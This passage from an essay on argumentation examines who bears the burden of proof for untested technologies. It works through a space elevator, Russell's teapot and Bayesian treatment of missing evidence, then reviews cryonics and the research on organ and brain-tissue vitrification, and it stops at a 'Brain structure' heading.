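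Their standard, read strictly, causes trouble for an untested technology. The engineer and the denier disagree about whether a space elevator is technologically possible, so if she had to show that it is before proposing one, she would have to win the argument before starting it. But Godden and Wells also give a weaker requirement, that a proposal must at least have no apparent feature that makes it "undoable". They let the people deliberating decide what counts as a satisfactory showing. The weaker version is the one to use here, and it would still rule out a space elevator made of ordinary steel cable.

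The engineer can also state the problem as a condition, as Jean did: if somebody could make a cable this strong, we could build an elevator like this. Or she could propose something smaller that is clearly possible now, such as testing a metre of a promising fibre.

Her phrasing shouldn't matter too much. If she says "this is worth looking at", she is recommending that someone spend an afternoon reading her paper, and a modest argument is enough for that. A request for a billion dollars is still a recommendation, even if she calls it a proposal.

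### What a doubter owes

Up to this point the doubter has had an easy time, because she has taken no position that she would need to defend.

In *On Pseudo-Skepticism*, a 1987 essay about claims of the paranormal, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi argued that someone who denies a claim has to prove their case, but someone who only doubts it does not. By his standard, a critic who blames an experimenter's result on a particular error has also made a claim and has to support it. Truzzi, who had helped found a leading American sceptics' organisation, complained that many critics who called themselves sceptics were really deniers and behaved as if they had no burden of proof.

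He was right to ask more of deniers than of doubters. But a doubter may still owe something, because otherwise she can answer every argument with "I'm not convinced", forever, and the engineer won't learn what would help. Van Laar and Krabbe (2011) note in *The burden of criticism* that some critical reactions give the arguer hardly any clue about how to respond, while others convey the reasons behind the criticism, so the arguer can address them. If the doubter adds that the engineer measured her fibre's strength on a piece a few millimetres long, the engineer knows what to test next.

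Van Laar and Krabbe call the critic's obligation a "burden of criticism". In *Criticism in Need of Clarification* (2014), van Laar holds that even a critic who merely doubts, without taking an opposing view, has some such burden. It is much lighter than a burden of proof, because the doubter has to explain what makes her hesitate but needn't produce an argument that would convince the engineer.

Rescorla says something similar about a person who challenges a very ordinary claim, such as "I have a physical body". In a passage that Aijaz and colleagues quote, he says that the challenger owes an explanation, not a proof, and should help the speaker find premises they both accept. He adds that the speaker must still defend the claim if the challenger gives no such help. That seems fair in the engineer's case too, because a doubter's failure to help is not evidence that the cable is strong enough.

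A doubter doesn't need to be an expert to meet this burden. A funding committee member who says "I don't see why it wouldn't snap" has told the engineer what to explain.

### The space elevator under each rule

*Burden of Proof in Philosophy* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) examines rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by its consequences, and concludes that none of them helps when inspected closely. The paper deals with classic problems of philosophy, where rival rules can give opposite answers and it is hard to say which to follow. In the dispute about the space elevator, however, the rules agree on quite a lot.

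| Rule | The engineer says "it's possible" | The denier says "it's impossible" | The doubter says "you haven't shown it" | The engineer says "you should pay for it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever asserts must prove | She must support it. | He must support it. | No burden of proof | She must support it. |
| Whoever departs from accepted opinion must prove | She must, if her audience thinks it impossible. | He must, if his audience thinks it possible. | No burden, unless she doubts something generally accepted | She must, because she wants a change. |
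| Every challenged claim needs support (Rescorla) | She must, if challenged. | He must, if challenged. | She should say which premises she would accept. | She must, if challenged. |
| The burden follows the cost of error (Dare and Kingsbury, Aijaz and colleagues) | She needs evidence as good as the denier's, and probably presents hers first. | He needs evidence as good as the engineer's. | No position to support | She must, if wasting the money would be worse than missing the chance. |
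| Recommenders owe more than proposers (Godden and Wells) | Not covered, unless she is proposing to build one | Not covered, except as an objection to a proposal | She may ask for support. | She must show that they should pay. |
| Deniers owe proof and doubters don't (Truzzi) | She must support it. | He must support it. | No burden of proof | Not covered |
| Critics owe an explanation (van Laar and Krabbe) | Not covered | Not covered | She should explain her doubt. | Not covered |

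No rule in the table requires the doubter to prove that a space elevator is impossible, or lets the engineer have the money merely because nobody has proved her wrong. Every rule that covers the denier's claim requires him to support it, except the rule about accepted opinion.

That rule differs from the others because it is hard to say what people accept about space elevators. The engineer can say that her design uses only standard orbital mechanics, which every physicist accepts. The denier can say that everyone knows no existing cable is strong enough. Both are correct, but neither statement settles whether a strong enough cable is possible. The rule is still useful when applied to particular premises. Nobody needs to defend the law of gravity, but anyone who says that a fibre can or can't reach a certain strength should give a reason.

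The rules also differ on how much the doubter should explain. This affects how useful the conversation is, but not what the engineer or the denier has to support.

### Each side argues for what it asserts

This agreement supports a working rule that each side argues for exactly what it asserts. If the engineer says that a space elevator is possible, she has to give reasons to think that some design is consistent with the laws of nature. She doesn't have to show that it would be cheap or that anyone will build it. If she adds that one will be running by 2060, she also has to argue for the date, which depends heavily on the cost and the state of fibre research.

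The denier's burden also depends on what he claims. If he says "never", he must give an argument that covers every design. To defend "not by 2060", he can argue that the cable doesn't exist, that nobody is paying for it and that large projects run late, without appealing to a law of nature. Many people who call a technology impossible would be content to defend something like this, and they would save themselves a lot of work by saying so at the start.

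If neither side gives a good argument, nobody else has to accept either claim. An undecided funder will turn the engineer down, because she is asking for money and so has the burden of persuasion. How convinced he needs to be depends on what he stands to lose and gain. The denier shouldn't later cite the refusal as evidence that the elevator wouldn't work.

People who assert very little have very little to prove under this assignment, which could be seen as rewarding evasion, but they also give others very little reason to act. If the engineer says only that a space elevator is possible, an investor can agree with her and still decline to invest.

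People can evade the burden of proof by making claims without appearing to. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of someone who asks, "Do you think my successful cold fusion experiment will get publicity?" The speaker takes for granted that the experiment succeeded, and the listener can fairly ask for evidence of that before discussing publicity. If the engineer shows investors a timetable with an opening ceremony on it, she has also made a forecast, even if she never says "it will open in 2060". A speaker's claims should include whatever a reasonable listener would take her to be telling them.

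### "Can it work?" and "Is it safe?"

Whether a space elevator could work and whether it would be safe are separate questions. A working elevator could still be dangerous, since a broken cable might fall on people or hit satellites, and trying to build one could be dangerous even if it could never work. People easily confuse the two questions because both come up when somebody wants permission to build. A critic who fears a falling cable may end up arguing that nobody could make the cable, which is much harder to defend than his actual concern.

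Precautionary rules shift the burden of proof only on the question of safety. In *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) explain that some versions of the principle require advocates of a potentially hazardous activity to prove that it is safe enough, while those who want precautions needn't first prove that it is hazardous. Other versions are less demanding. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage, but nobody has to prove that an activity is safe. Under the more demanding versions, the engineer would have to show that a falling cable wouldn't kill people before she could put one up, for the same reason that Tim has to vouch for his ladder. But the danger of a falling cable is no evidence that the cable would snap under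 its own weight, so the denier still has to argue for that. Even if the engineer proved that the elevator would work, she would still have to show that it was safe. If she couldn't, a regulator could forbid it without taking a view on whether it would work.

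## Check whether the hypothesis resembles an orbiting teapot

A denier who is asked for an argument may reply that nobody has to disprove a teapot orbiting the sun. The philosopher Bertrand Russell invented this teapot to make a point about religion, and sceptics can use it against any claim that nobody has disproved. The comparison fits some claims about untested technologies much better than others.

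### What Russell argued

The teapot comes from Russell's *Is There a God?* (1952), an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned for a hundred guineas and then, for reasons nobody knows, never printed. Russell complained that many religious people expect sceptics to disprove their dogmas, when they should be proving them. His argument goes like this:

1. Suppose he says that a china teapot is circling the sun between Earth and Mars.
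2. He is careful to add that it is too small for even the most powerful telescopes to reveal, so nobody can prove him wrong.
3. If he then says that nobody has any business doubting him, because nobody can prove him wrong, people will rightly think he is talking nonsense.
4. If ancient books mentioned the teapot and schools taught children about it, people would think the doubters were eccentric. But a belief can be widespread without being reasonable.

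The argument shows that failing to disprove a claim is no reason to believe it.

The teapot analogy doesn't show that a claim is false. In the article that introduced it, Russell said he would not "assert dogmatically" that the universe has no purpose, only that there was no evidence of one. In 1958 he went further, saying that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough to matter in practice and that he thought the Christian God just as unlikely. That is a claim about probability, and it needs a separate argument.

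### Why people disbelieve in the teapot

Most people are sure the teapot isn't there, and the lack of evidence for it can't be their only reason. Bishop, in his review of *The Right to Believe*, a collection of philosophy papers, reports a counterexample from Peter van Inwagen. You have no good reason to believe that a fair coin will land heads, but you shouldn't conclude that it won't. Alvin Plantinga gives a similar example in an interview quoted in The Secular Frontier's *Plantinga on the Alleged “Irrationality” of Atheism* (2014). Nobody concludes that the number of stars is odd just because there is no good evidence that it is even.

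According to van Inwagen, our background knowledge gives the teapot a tiny prior probability, which is the probability we give it before considering any particular piece of evidence. Plantinga describes some of this knowledge in a passage reprinted in Theologie.nl's *is atheism irrational*. As far as we know, a teapot could be orbiting the sun only if a country with a space programme had launched it. No such country would waste its money on that, and if one had, we would have heard about it on the news. The case against the teapot was even stronger when Russell wrote, five years before anyone put anything into orbit.

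Sharlow, in *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*, replaces Russell's teapot with an oblong rock that has two craters. Space is full of rocks of all shapes, so it would be surprising if there were none like it. His other example is an unknown bird, about the size of a sparrow, living deep in the Amazon jungle. We have no direct evidence for the teapot, the rock or the bird, but only the teapot seems silly. Sharlow concludes that Russell's example shows, at most, that unproven things are unbelievable when we already know them to be improbable.

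Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, also thinks the comparison with God assumes that atheism was already plausible. He further objects that an atheist and a theist, unlike two people who disagree about the teapot, can't agree about everything else in the world, because the atheist is committed to some other explanation of why the universe exists and is the way it is.

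Denying that a technology is possible also sometimes commits a critic to more than he realises. If he says that no machine could ever make sugar from air, water and sunlight, he has to believe that leaves, which do this, have something no machine could have. The engineer can fairly ask what it is.

One reply to these objections is that they miss Russell's 1952 argument, which defended only doubt. Sharlow agrees that this version seems reasonable. The Secular Frontier replies to Plantinga that many people who call themselves atheists only lack a belief in God, and that the lack of evidence is enough to justify this. It accepts that an atheist who denies that God exists has a burden of proof, but says this burden is lighter than the theist's because theism has a lower prior probability. Whether or not that is right about theism, it concedes that the burden depends partly on prior probability.

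An atheist could also defend the comparison by saying that there is independent evidence against God, just as there is against the teapot. Sharlow answers that the argument then rests entirely on that evidence and the teapot adds nothing. That is a little harsh, since the teapot helps people see that a claim can be both impossible to disprove and very unlikely. But he is right that the comparison can't replace the evidence.

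A sceptic who says that a proposed device is "just like Russell's teapot" is claiming that what we already know makes the device very unlikely to work, so he should say what that knowledge is.

### Four questions to ask about a technology

In two invented examples, a biochemist and a salesman each say they can keep milk fresh for a month without a fridge. The biochemist proposes lining the carton with a protein that kills bacteria, while the salesman proposes hanging a crystal on it.

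| Question | The lined carton | The crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a known mechanism? | Yes. A protein in egg white bursts some kinds of bacteria, and bacteria spoil milk. | No. He says the crystal gives off a field that bacteria avoid, but nobody has ever detected one. |
| Could a test ever decide the matter? | Yes. She could fill 100 lined cartons and 100 ordinary ones, leave them in a warm room for a month and count the bacteria. | The same trial would decide it, except that he says the field collapses whenever anyone checks the milk. |
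| Did its supporter shape the claim to escape testing? | No. If the milk goes sour, she was wrong about this lining. | Yes. He added the part about checking after his first batch went sour. |
| Does its supporter demand belief, or only examination? | She wants a dairy to run the trial. | He says people should accept that it works unless they can prove it doesn't. |

A dairy can ignore the crystal because it is very like the teapot. The carton isn't like the teapot, but it may still fail. For example, the egg-white protein works poorly against some common bacteria, so the milk might go sour anyway. Her answers only give the dairy a reason to look at her proposal.

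Real cases are often less clear. A treatment can work even if its supporters are wrong about how. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject the theory behind acupuncture, which involves an energy called qi that modern science has never found. But they think there may now be enough evidence of limited benefits for sceptics to reconsider rejecting acupuncture outright. Direct evidence can therefore make up for a missing mechanism. An untested technology has no direct evidence yet, so the mechanism matters more.

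A test may also be impossible only for now, as with cryonics, since nobody can yet try to revive a patient. This makes cryonics hard to assess, but a future test could still count against it, whereas the salesman's claim about his crystal will be no easier to test in a hundred years.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has shaped a claim to escape testing, because honest proponents also have to explain missing evidence. Pigliucci and Boudry ask whether the explanation has independent support. Biologists say the fossil record has gaps because fossils form only under rare conditions, and we have good reasons to believe this apart from wanting to defend evolution. People who believe that aliens visit Earth often blame a government cover-up for the lack of good evidence, but the main reason to believe in the cover-up is that it protects the original claim.

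Proponents can also escape testing by weakening the claim until it has little content. Sharlow points out that leprechauns who behaved as they do in folklore would have left traces by now. You could say instead that they are spirits who never touch anything, but those aren't the leprechauns of folklore. Similarly, if the salesman says that his crystal protects the "vitality" of the milk even when it turns sour, he is no longer selling what he advertised.

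Russell was attacking people who treated doubt as an offence. The biochemist can ask a dairy to check her calculations without doing this, but she would be doing it if she said that the dairy must accept the carton because it couldn't find a mistake. Critics have accused someone who proposed a plan to reverse ageing of making this kind of demand. People sometimes make it by wearing out their opponents. Pigliucci and Boudry describe a "mug's game" in which UFO believers keep producing unexplained sightings and count each one that sceptics can't explain as a point in their favour. Even keen sceptics admit they can't identify up to 10% of reported UFOs, but they may lack the time or the records.

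### The same argument can be good or bad

Arguing from ignorance is sometimes reasonable, as it was for the judge in Walton's dry-cleaning example. Pigliucci and Boudry add that you can't tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones by their form.

They compare Senator Joseph McCarthy, who accused people of being communists because nothing in their files disproved it, with a biologist who has just discovered a species. She assumes it uses DNA to pass on its traits, because nothing suggests otherwise. Her argument has the same form as McCarthy's, but it is sensible because so many other species use DNA. McCarthy had no comparable reason to think the people he accused were communists. He also risked ruining innocent people.

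The critic's version works the same way. "Nobody has shown that the crystal works, so it doesn't" is reasonable because we know a lot about crystals and milk. The same argument is much weaker when applied to the lined carton. An essay on the tutoring site Tutor Hunt points out that if weak evidence were enough to make a hypothesis false, scientists would have to reject new hypotheses before investigating them.

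### Bayes' rule and extraordinary claims

Hahn and Oaksford's approach, which treats arguments as changes in probability, makes these differences easier to see. It uses Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change your confidence in a hypothesis. The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence, then:

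P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after you see the evidence. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose you give the lined carton a 20% chance of working and the crystal one chance in a million. The dairy tries both, and each time the milk is still fresh after a month. You think this result had a 90% chance if the product works and a 5% chance if it doesn't, since somebody might have mixed up the cartons. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 for each.

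For the carton, the odds rise from 0.25 to 4.5, a probability of about 82%. For the crystal, they rise from about one in a million to 18 in a million, so the chance that it works is still only about one in 56,000. It is far more likely that somebody filled the cartons with long-life milk.

This is why the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" makes sense. Pigliucci and Boudry trace the idea to the philosopher David Hume and say that it is sound but incomplete, because people also need a way to decide what counts as extraordinary. In terms of Bayes' rule, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. Evidence for the crystal would need a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 million to make it as probable as the carton is after one trial.

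Ordinary, inexpensive evidence can be enough. Five successful trials of the crystal, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, would have a combined ratio of about 1.9 million, which would make the crystal more likely than not to work. But you can multiply the ratios only if the trials are independent. If the same supplier sent long-life milk every time, five trials would be hardly better than one. This is why it matters so much that other people repeat a surprising result. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published apparent evidence that people can sense the future. Pigliucci and Boudry argue that his hypothesis was so improbable that its supporters still had to replicate the result. Later attempts to replicate it failed.

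People also use "extraordinary" to mean that something would have enormous consequences. A carton that kept milk fresh for a month might save many lives in places without electricity. This doesn't make the carton any less likely to work, but it does make rejecting it by mistake more harmful. Being wrong about Russell's teapot would do little harm either way, as Pigliucci and Boudry point out, so only its low probability matters. A funder might reasonably pay to test a technology that will probably fail if it could do enough good.

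### When missing evidence counts

"If it were possible, somebody would have done it by now" is a common argument against untested technologies. Sometimes it is a good one.

*Atheism and Agnosticism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017) considers several versions of the principle behind the teapot argument, that lacking grounds for a claim is a reason to think it false. If that were always true, you should expect a coin not to land heads, because you have no grounds for thinking it will. If the principle applied only to claims that something exists, you would have to reject intelligent life in distant galaxies, which could easily exist without our having any evidence of it. The most promising version applies only where we would expect to have evidence if the claim were true. Kraay (2024), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, accepts a similar condition in a debate about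 whether God could have good reasons for allowing evil.

*You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives an everyday example and a scientific one. If you look for your keys on a bookshelf and see only books, you can conclude that the keys aren't there. Astronomers looked for a planet called Vulcan, which would have explained oddities in Mercury's orbit, and when they failed to find it, they concluded that it didn't exist. Without these searches, there would have been much less reason to draw either conclusion.

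We can use Bayes' rule to put numbers on this. Suppose you give a 30% chance to the claim that some protein lining could keep milk fresh for a month. This is a little higher than the 20% for the biochemist's own carton, because another lining might work even if hers doesn't. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Nobody has made such a lining work. Leaving aside mistakes and fraud, you were certain to see no success if it is impossible, but if it is possible, the chance of seeing none depends on how hard people have tried.

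| How hard people have tried | Chance of a success by now, if such a lining is possible | Likelihood ratio for seeing none | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many laboratories, for decades | 0.9 | 0.1 / 1 = 0.1 | 0.043 | About 0.04 |
| A few serious attempts | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | 0.21 | About 0.18 |
| Hardly anyone has tried | 0.02 | 0.98 / 1 = 0.98 | 0.42 | About 0.30 |

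If many laboratories have tried for decades, their lack of success lowers the probability that the technology is feasible from 30% to about 4%. If hardly anyone has tried, the probability barely changes, so a critic who says "nobody has ever done it" is right but has given almost no reason to think that it can't be done.

If seeing a success would raise the probability you give a hypothesis, not seeing one must lower it, at least slightly. An Econlib post explains that this is because your present probability is an average of what it would be in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore strictly wrong, but it is still good advice when the change is as small as the one in the bottom row.

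Like failed prototypes, decades of research into a single protein would count mainly against that protein, and much less against linings in general.

The biochemist's critic can begin by explaining why someone should have succeeded by now, perhaps because dairies would have made a fortune from it. She then has to produce a success or explain why there hasn't been one, for example because the protein was too expensive until last year. If her explanation has independent support, the lack of a success no longer counts against her, and the critic can look for other evidence that ought to exist. Pigliucci and Boudry say that the burden of proof moves during such an exchange, although Prakken and Sartor would call this the tactical burden. It moves only after someone has explained why the evidence should exist.

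The calculation applies when nobody has seen a success. It is harder to apply to the claim "I've never heard a good argument for it". Eva and Hartmann note that standard Bayesian theory has no agreed way to update on the absence of relevant evidence. If many capable people have tried and failed to produce a good argument, you can treat their failure as an observation and ask how likely it was. If you have only read one brochure, not having heard a good argument tells you very little.

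### Do priors just move the disagreement?

The calculations depended on numbers that nobody had measured. A critic who gives the lined carton a 2% chance will reach different conclusions from someone who gives it 20%, and each can accuse the other of choosing a prior to get the desired answer. The dispute seems to have shifted from who has the burden of proof to which prior is right.

Pigliucci and Boudry illustrate this problem with a UFO enthusiast who has heard about so many sightings that he now thinks any unexplained light is probably a spacecraft. His beliefs may be consistent, but Pigliucci and Boudry don't think this entitles him to shift the burden of proof to everyone else. They want people to base their priors on common background knowledge, and suggest using the agreement of relevant experts where no objective figure is available. UFO enthusiasts don't count as relevant experts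 because they haven't convinced scientists of their expertise.

Relying on expert opinion works well for flying saucers, but less well for new technologies. Microbiologists, dairy scientists and packaging engineers might all have relevant knowledge about the carton, and they might disagree. The biochemist is a recognised scientist herself, and she may have studied this lining more than anyone else. Expert opinion can also be wrong, as doctors were about ulcers, and there may be none if nobody has considered the idea before. In that case, Pigliucci and Boudry say, the burden arguably falls on whoever is making the new or interesting claim. The biochemist would then have to make her case first, but this doesn't give anyone a prior for her claim.

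A better way to deal with the disagreement is to break the prior into parts. Suppose the biochemist thinks there is an 80% chance that the protein will stick to the carton, a 50% chance that it will then stay active for a month, and a 50% chance that, if it does, it will kill enough of the right bacteria. Multiplying these gives her 20%. The critic accepts her first two figures but puts the third at 5%, so he gets 2%. They now know that they disagree only about whether the protein will kill enough bacteria. She can test that within days by putting the protein in a dish of milk, which costs much less than a month-long trial.

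So it can be useful to move the disagreement to something people can check. Pigliucci and Boudry also argue that, other things being equal, a hypothesis that assumes more has a lower prior, because it can be wrong in more ways. A design with ten untested parts will usually have a low probability of working, even if each part looks promising.

Strong evidence also makes the original disagreement less important. If the biochemist and the critic saw a result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, her 20% would become 99.6% and his 2% would become about 95%. But the dairy has to decide whether to pay for a trial before anyone has tested the carton. At that stage the priors matter a great deal, and reasonable people may still disagree about them after looking at all the available evidence.

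No evidence can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Pigliucci and Boudry say people should avoid both, except where a hypothesis contradicts itself. If the critic says the carton will "never" work and means that the probability is zero, no trial could persuade him, and his own claim is as hard to test as the salesman's. If he only means that there is one chance in a thousand, a result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should bring him to about even odds, and the biochemist can ask him what kind of trial would produce such a result.

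## Set how much evidence is enough when the main test cannot yet be run

How much evidence is enough depends on whether someone is about to discuss a technology, fund a test of it, or rely on it. Mistakes usually become more serious in that order. A dairy can pay for a trial of the biochemist's lined carton without being sure that it works, but it would need to be much surer before selling month-old milk. Since the burden of proof rises with the seriousness of a mistake, a simple calculation can set a standard of proof for each decision.

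### When a test is worth funding, and when a device is worth relying on

Suppose an engineer has designed an inflatable flood barrier for a town on a river, and nobody has ever built one. A test would cost the town $1 million, and success would be worth $50 million. If p is the chance of success, the test pays on average when:

p × 50 > 1, so p > 1/50 = 2%

Now suppose the town owns a barrier and has to decide whether to rely on it this winter instead of stacking sandbags. This would gain the town $10 million if the barrier works and lose it $50 million if the barrier fails, so it pays on average when:

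p × 10 > (1 − p) × 50, so p > 50/60, or about 83%

If everyone agrees that the barrier has a 20% chance of working, the town should pay for the test and keep stacking sandbags. A councillor's objection that "you haven't shown that it works" is a good reason not to rely on the barrier, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. Even a successful test might not be enough for the town to rely on the barrier. One good trial of the lined carton raised its chance of working from 20% to about 82%, and equally good evidence for the barrier would leave it just short of the 83% required.

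Discussing the barrier takes much less evidence. Suppose an afternoon of the town surveyor's time costs $500, and finding a design worth testing would be worth $1 million. She should spend the afternoon reading the engineer's paper if there is more than one chance in 2,000 that it contains such a design. This lower standard is close to what lawyers call the burden of production.

The 2% figure counts a failed test as wasted money, but the test might show that only the seams leaked, which the engineer could fix. It also leaves out other uses for the $1 million. If ten proposals clear the threshold and the town can afford one, the engineer has to show that hers is among the best. And a barrier could pass its test and still burst in a real flood, so p must be the chance of getting a barrier worth having, which is lower than the chance of passing.

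The 83% figure is an average, which suits an insurer with barriers in a thousand towns better than a single town that one flood could ruin. It also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If taxpayers on the hill get the savings and people by the river bear the losses, those by the river can fairly ask for better evidence.

Proponents can also lower the threshold by exaggerating the value of success. If the engineer says that success would be worth $50 billion, then by her figure the test is worth running if the chance of success is above 0.002%, and many bad ideas could pass. She has to support her estimates of both the value and the chance of success.

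### Cryonics and the demand for a revived patient

Nobody can run the main test of cryonics, because nobody can yet try to revive a patient. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, the cryptographer Ralph Merkle describes a proper trial. Doctors would cryopreserve the members of one group when they died, give the other group conventional treatment, and count the survivors a century later. Merkle expects the conventionally treated group to do poorly. But people have to decide now whether to sign up, and some already have. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (Radomski and Vita-More, 2026) reports that three cryonics organisations had 2,859 members between them in September 2024.

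In *When Science Can't Help*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) distinguishes a technology that hasn't been proven from one that has been tested and failed. He thinks the many critics who say they will believe in cryonics when somebody revives a patient confuse the two. Without a definite experiment, he says, the scientific verdict on cryonics is "Not proven", and anyone who takes this as a rejection has gone a step beyond the science. He contrasts cryonics with a drug trial in which 57% of the patients who took the drug recovered, as did 56% of those who didn't. Some people would call that "not proven" too, but he would conclude that the drug doesn't work well, if at all. The drug, unlike cryonics, had a fair chance to show an effect.

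His reasoning is the same as in the missing-evidence calculation. If snake oil cured cancer, Yudkowsky points out, doctors would be reporting amazing recoveries. But even if doctors in 2150 will be able to revive today's patients, doctors today can't. We should therefore expect to see no revivals so far whether or not cryonics will eventually work:

P(no revival yet | it will work) ≈ P(no revival yet | it won't work) ≈ 1

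The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the lack of a revival should hardly change anyone's mind. Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that critics are entitled to arguments and whatever evidence people could reasonably obtain, but not to a particular proof, such as a revived mammal, that nobody could supply yet even if the claim were true.

The rule seems right, but it only exempts advocates of cryonics from having to demonstrate a revival. If future doctors will be able to restore today's patients, today's procedures must preserve whatever in the brain stores memories and personality. Researchers can look for evidence of that preservation now, and if they look properly and don't find it, its absence counts against cryonics.

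Yudkowsky also repeats Mike Li's comparison of waiting for a revival to refusing to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital. It shows well that waiting can do harm. But people who get into an ambulance know that the hospital exists and that ambulances usually arrive, and the equivalents of both are disputed in cryonics.

### The critics' reply

*A survey of anti-cryonics writing* (2010) found almost no technical rebuttals, though its author was considering signing up for cryonics and had looked for the best case against it. The well-known sceptic Michael Shermer had compared a preserved brain to thawed strawberries, which turn to mush, but cryonics organisations use chemicals that prevent most of the ice from forming. The author emailed several public critics to ask for something better to read. Only Shermer replied, and he recommended three writers. Two were advocates of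 cryonics, and the third thought it technically feasible.

The lack of a rebuttal from specialists is weak evidence for cryonics, because they may have thought that one wasn't worth their time. Their lack of support is also weak evidence against it, because, according to the survey, a cryobiologist who came to support cryonics would have had to keep quiet or face expulsion from the Society for Cryobiology under a 1982 by-law.

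A critic who answered the survey on the forum LessWrong saw no need to rebut the technical work, because it showed only that cryonics was plausible. The critic thought the case for cryonics rested on expectations about future discoveries, and wanted more direct evidence before spending money on it, as physicists and biologists would. Others replied that expectations can rest on evidence too. Physicists took neutrinos seriously for years on very indirect evidence, and nobody insisted on one specific experiment.

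The critic was right that a doubter doesn't have to refute a plausibility argument. Indirect evidence also leaves more room for error, since each step from the evidence to the conclusion could be wrong. But the critic also said that on current evidence cryonics clearly doesn't work. That is a denial, not just a doubt, and a lack of direct evidence isn't enough to support it.

### What researchers can test now

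For cryonics to succeed, the brain must still contain the person's memories when preservation begins, and the procedure must keep them. The patient must then stay cold for decades or centuries, until somebody develops a way to repair and revive them and chooses to use it. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, writing on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, accepts that the ultimate test, reviving a mammal, is far off, but says researchers can work towards it in steps.

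Many of these steps involve organs for transplant. Surgeons can keep a kidney for at most 36 hours before transplanting it, according to *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (Phelan, 2026), which is a strong reason to learn how to store kidneys at very low temperatures. The main obstacle is ice. Researchers avoid it by vitrification, in which they replace much of the water in the tissue with chemicals called cryoprotectants so that the tissue cools into a glass. Rewarming is also difficult, because ice can form if the organ warms too slowly, and the organ can crack if it warms unevenly.

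*Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* (2023) describes a method that worked in rats. Researchers put magnetic nanoparticles in the blood vessels of the kidneys and, after up to 100 days of storage, used a magnetic field to heat the kidneys from inside. They then transplanted the kidneys into rats whose own kidneys they had removed, and the transplants kept the rats alive with full kidney function.

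Larger organs are harder to cool and warm evenly. *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* (2025) reports tests of three cryoprotectant mixtures, only one of which vitrified at 3 litres. The researchers rewarmed up to 2 litres of that mixture evenly. They also vitrified pig livers but did not rewarm them.

In October 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported success with pig kidneys, which are about the size of human ones. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says the team stored the kidneys at −150 °C for months, and one for more than a year. After the team rewarmed the kidneys and transplanted them into pigs, the kidneys regained their colour and produced urine. The researchers have not yet shown that such a kidney can keep an animal alive long term.

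Preserved organs are some evidence that people could be preserved, because ice, cracking and toxic chemicals threaten brains as well as kidneys, and progress against them helps with both. A commenter on Sandberg's post therefore went too far in comparing this inference to treating quantum teleportation as evidence that we could teleport a person. But the evidence is limited, because a kidney only has to filter blood, while a brain might regain some activity and still have lost the person's memories.

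#### Memory and brain activity

The only direct test of memory used nematodes, worms about a millimetre long. Researchers trained the worms, then vitrified and revived them, and the worms still behaved as they had learned to. Radomski and Vita-More, one of whom ran the experiment, call it a proof of principle, but note that nobody has independently replicated it. They don't treat the result as direct evidence about mammals, because the worm has about 300 neurons and a person has roughly 86 billion.

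*Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites other evidence that long-term memory doesn't depend on continuous brain activity. In one kind of surgery, doctors cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops for a while. The patients wake up with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact, as do some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. Short-term memories are probably less robust. This supports the idea that the brain stores memories in its structure, but these patients were never cold enough to vitrify.

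German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, tested much lower temperatures on slices of mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. They soaked the slices, each about a third of a millimetre thick, in cryoprotectants, cooled them to −196 °C with liquid nitrogen and stored them for ten minutes to seven days.

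After rewarming, the slices used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh ones, and the chemicals alone accounted for nearly all of this drop. The neurons fired and passed signals to each other. The researchers then applied bursts of electrical pulses to see whether the connections between neurons would strengthen, a change that neuroscientists consider central to learning. At one much-studied connection, the response about an hour later was 158% of its earlier level in fresh slices and 138% in vitrified ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

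German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. In the brains that recovered, the connections could still grow stronger. But only one attempt in three produced tissue fit to test, and the researchers left the others out of the analysis, so they warn that these results may show the best case.

This experiment showed that the tissue could still change in the way learning requires, but it didn't test whether anything the mice had learned earlier survived. German told Science Focus (*We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, 2026) that the study removes the objection that adult brain tissue is too fragile for cryopreservation but doesn't demonstrate the preservation of a whole organism. According to the paper, the study has limited implications for cryonics because the mouse brains hadn't gone through the damage that occurs around a natural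 death.

Human brain cells also seem to tolerate vitrification. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (2026) reports that organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from human cells, had similar electrical activity whether or not they had been vitrified. Organoids have no memories, so this is evidence only about the cells.

#### Brain structure

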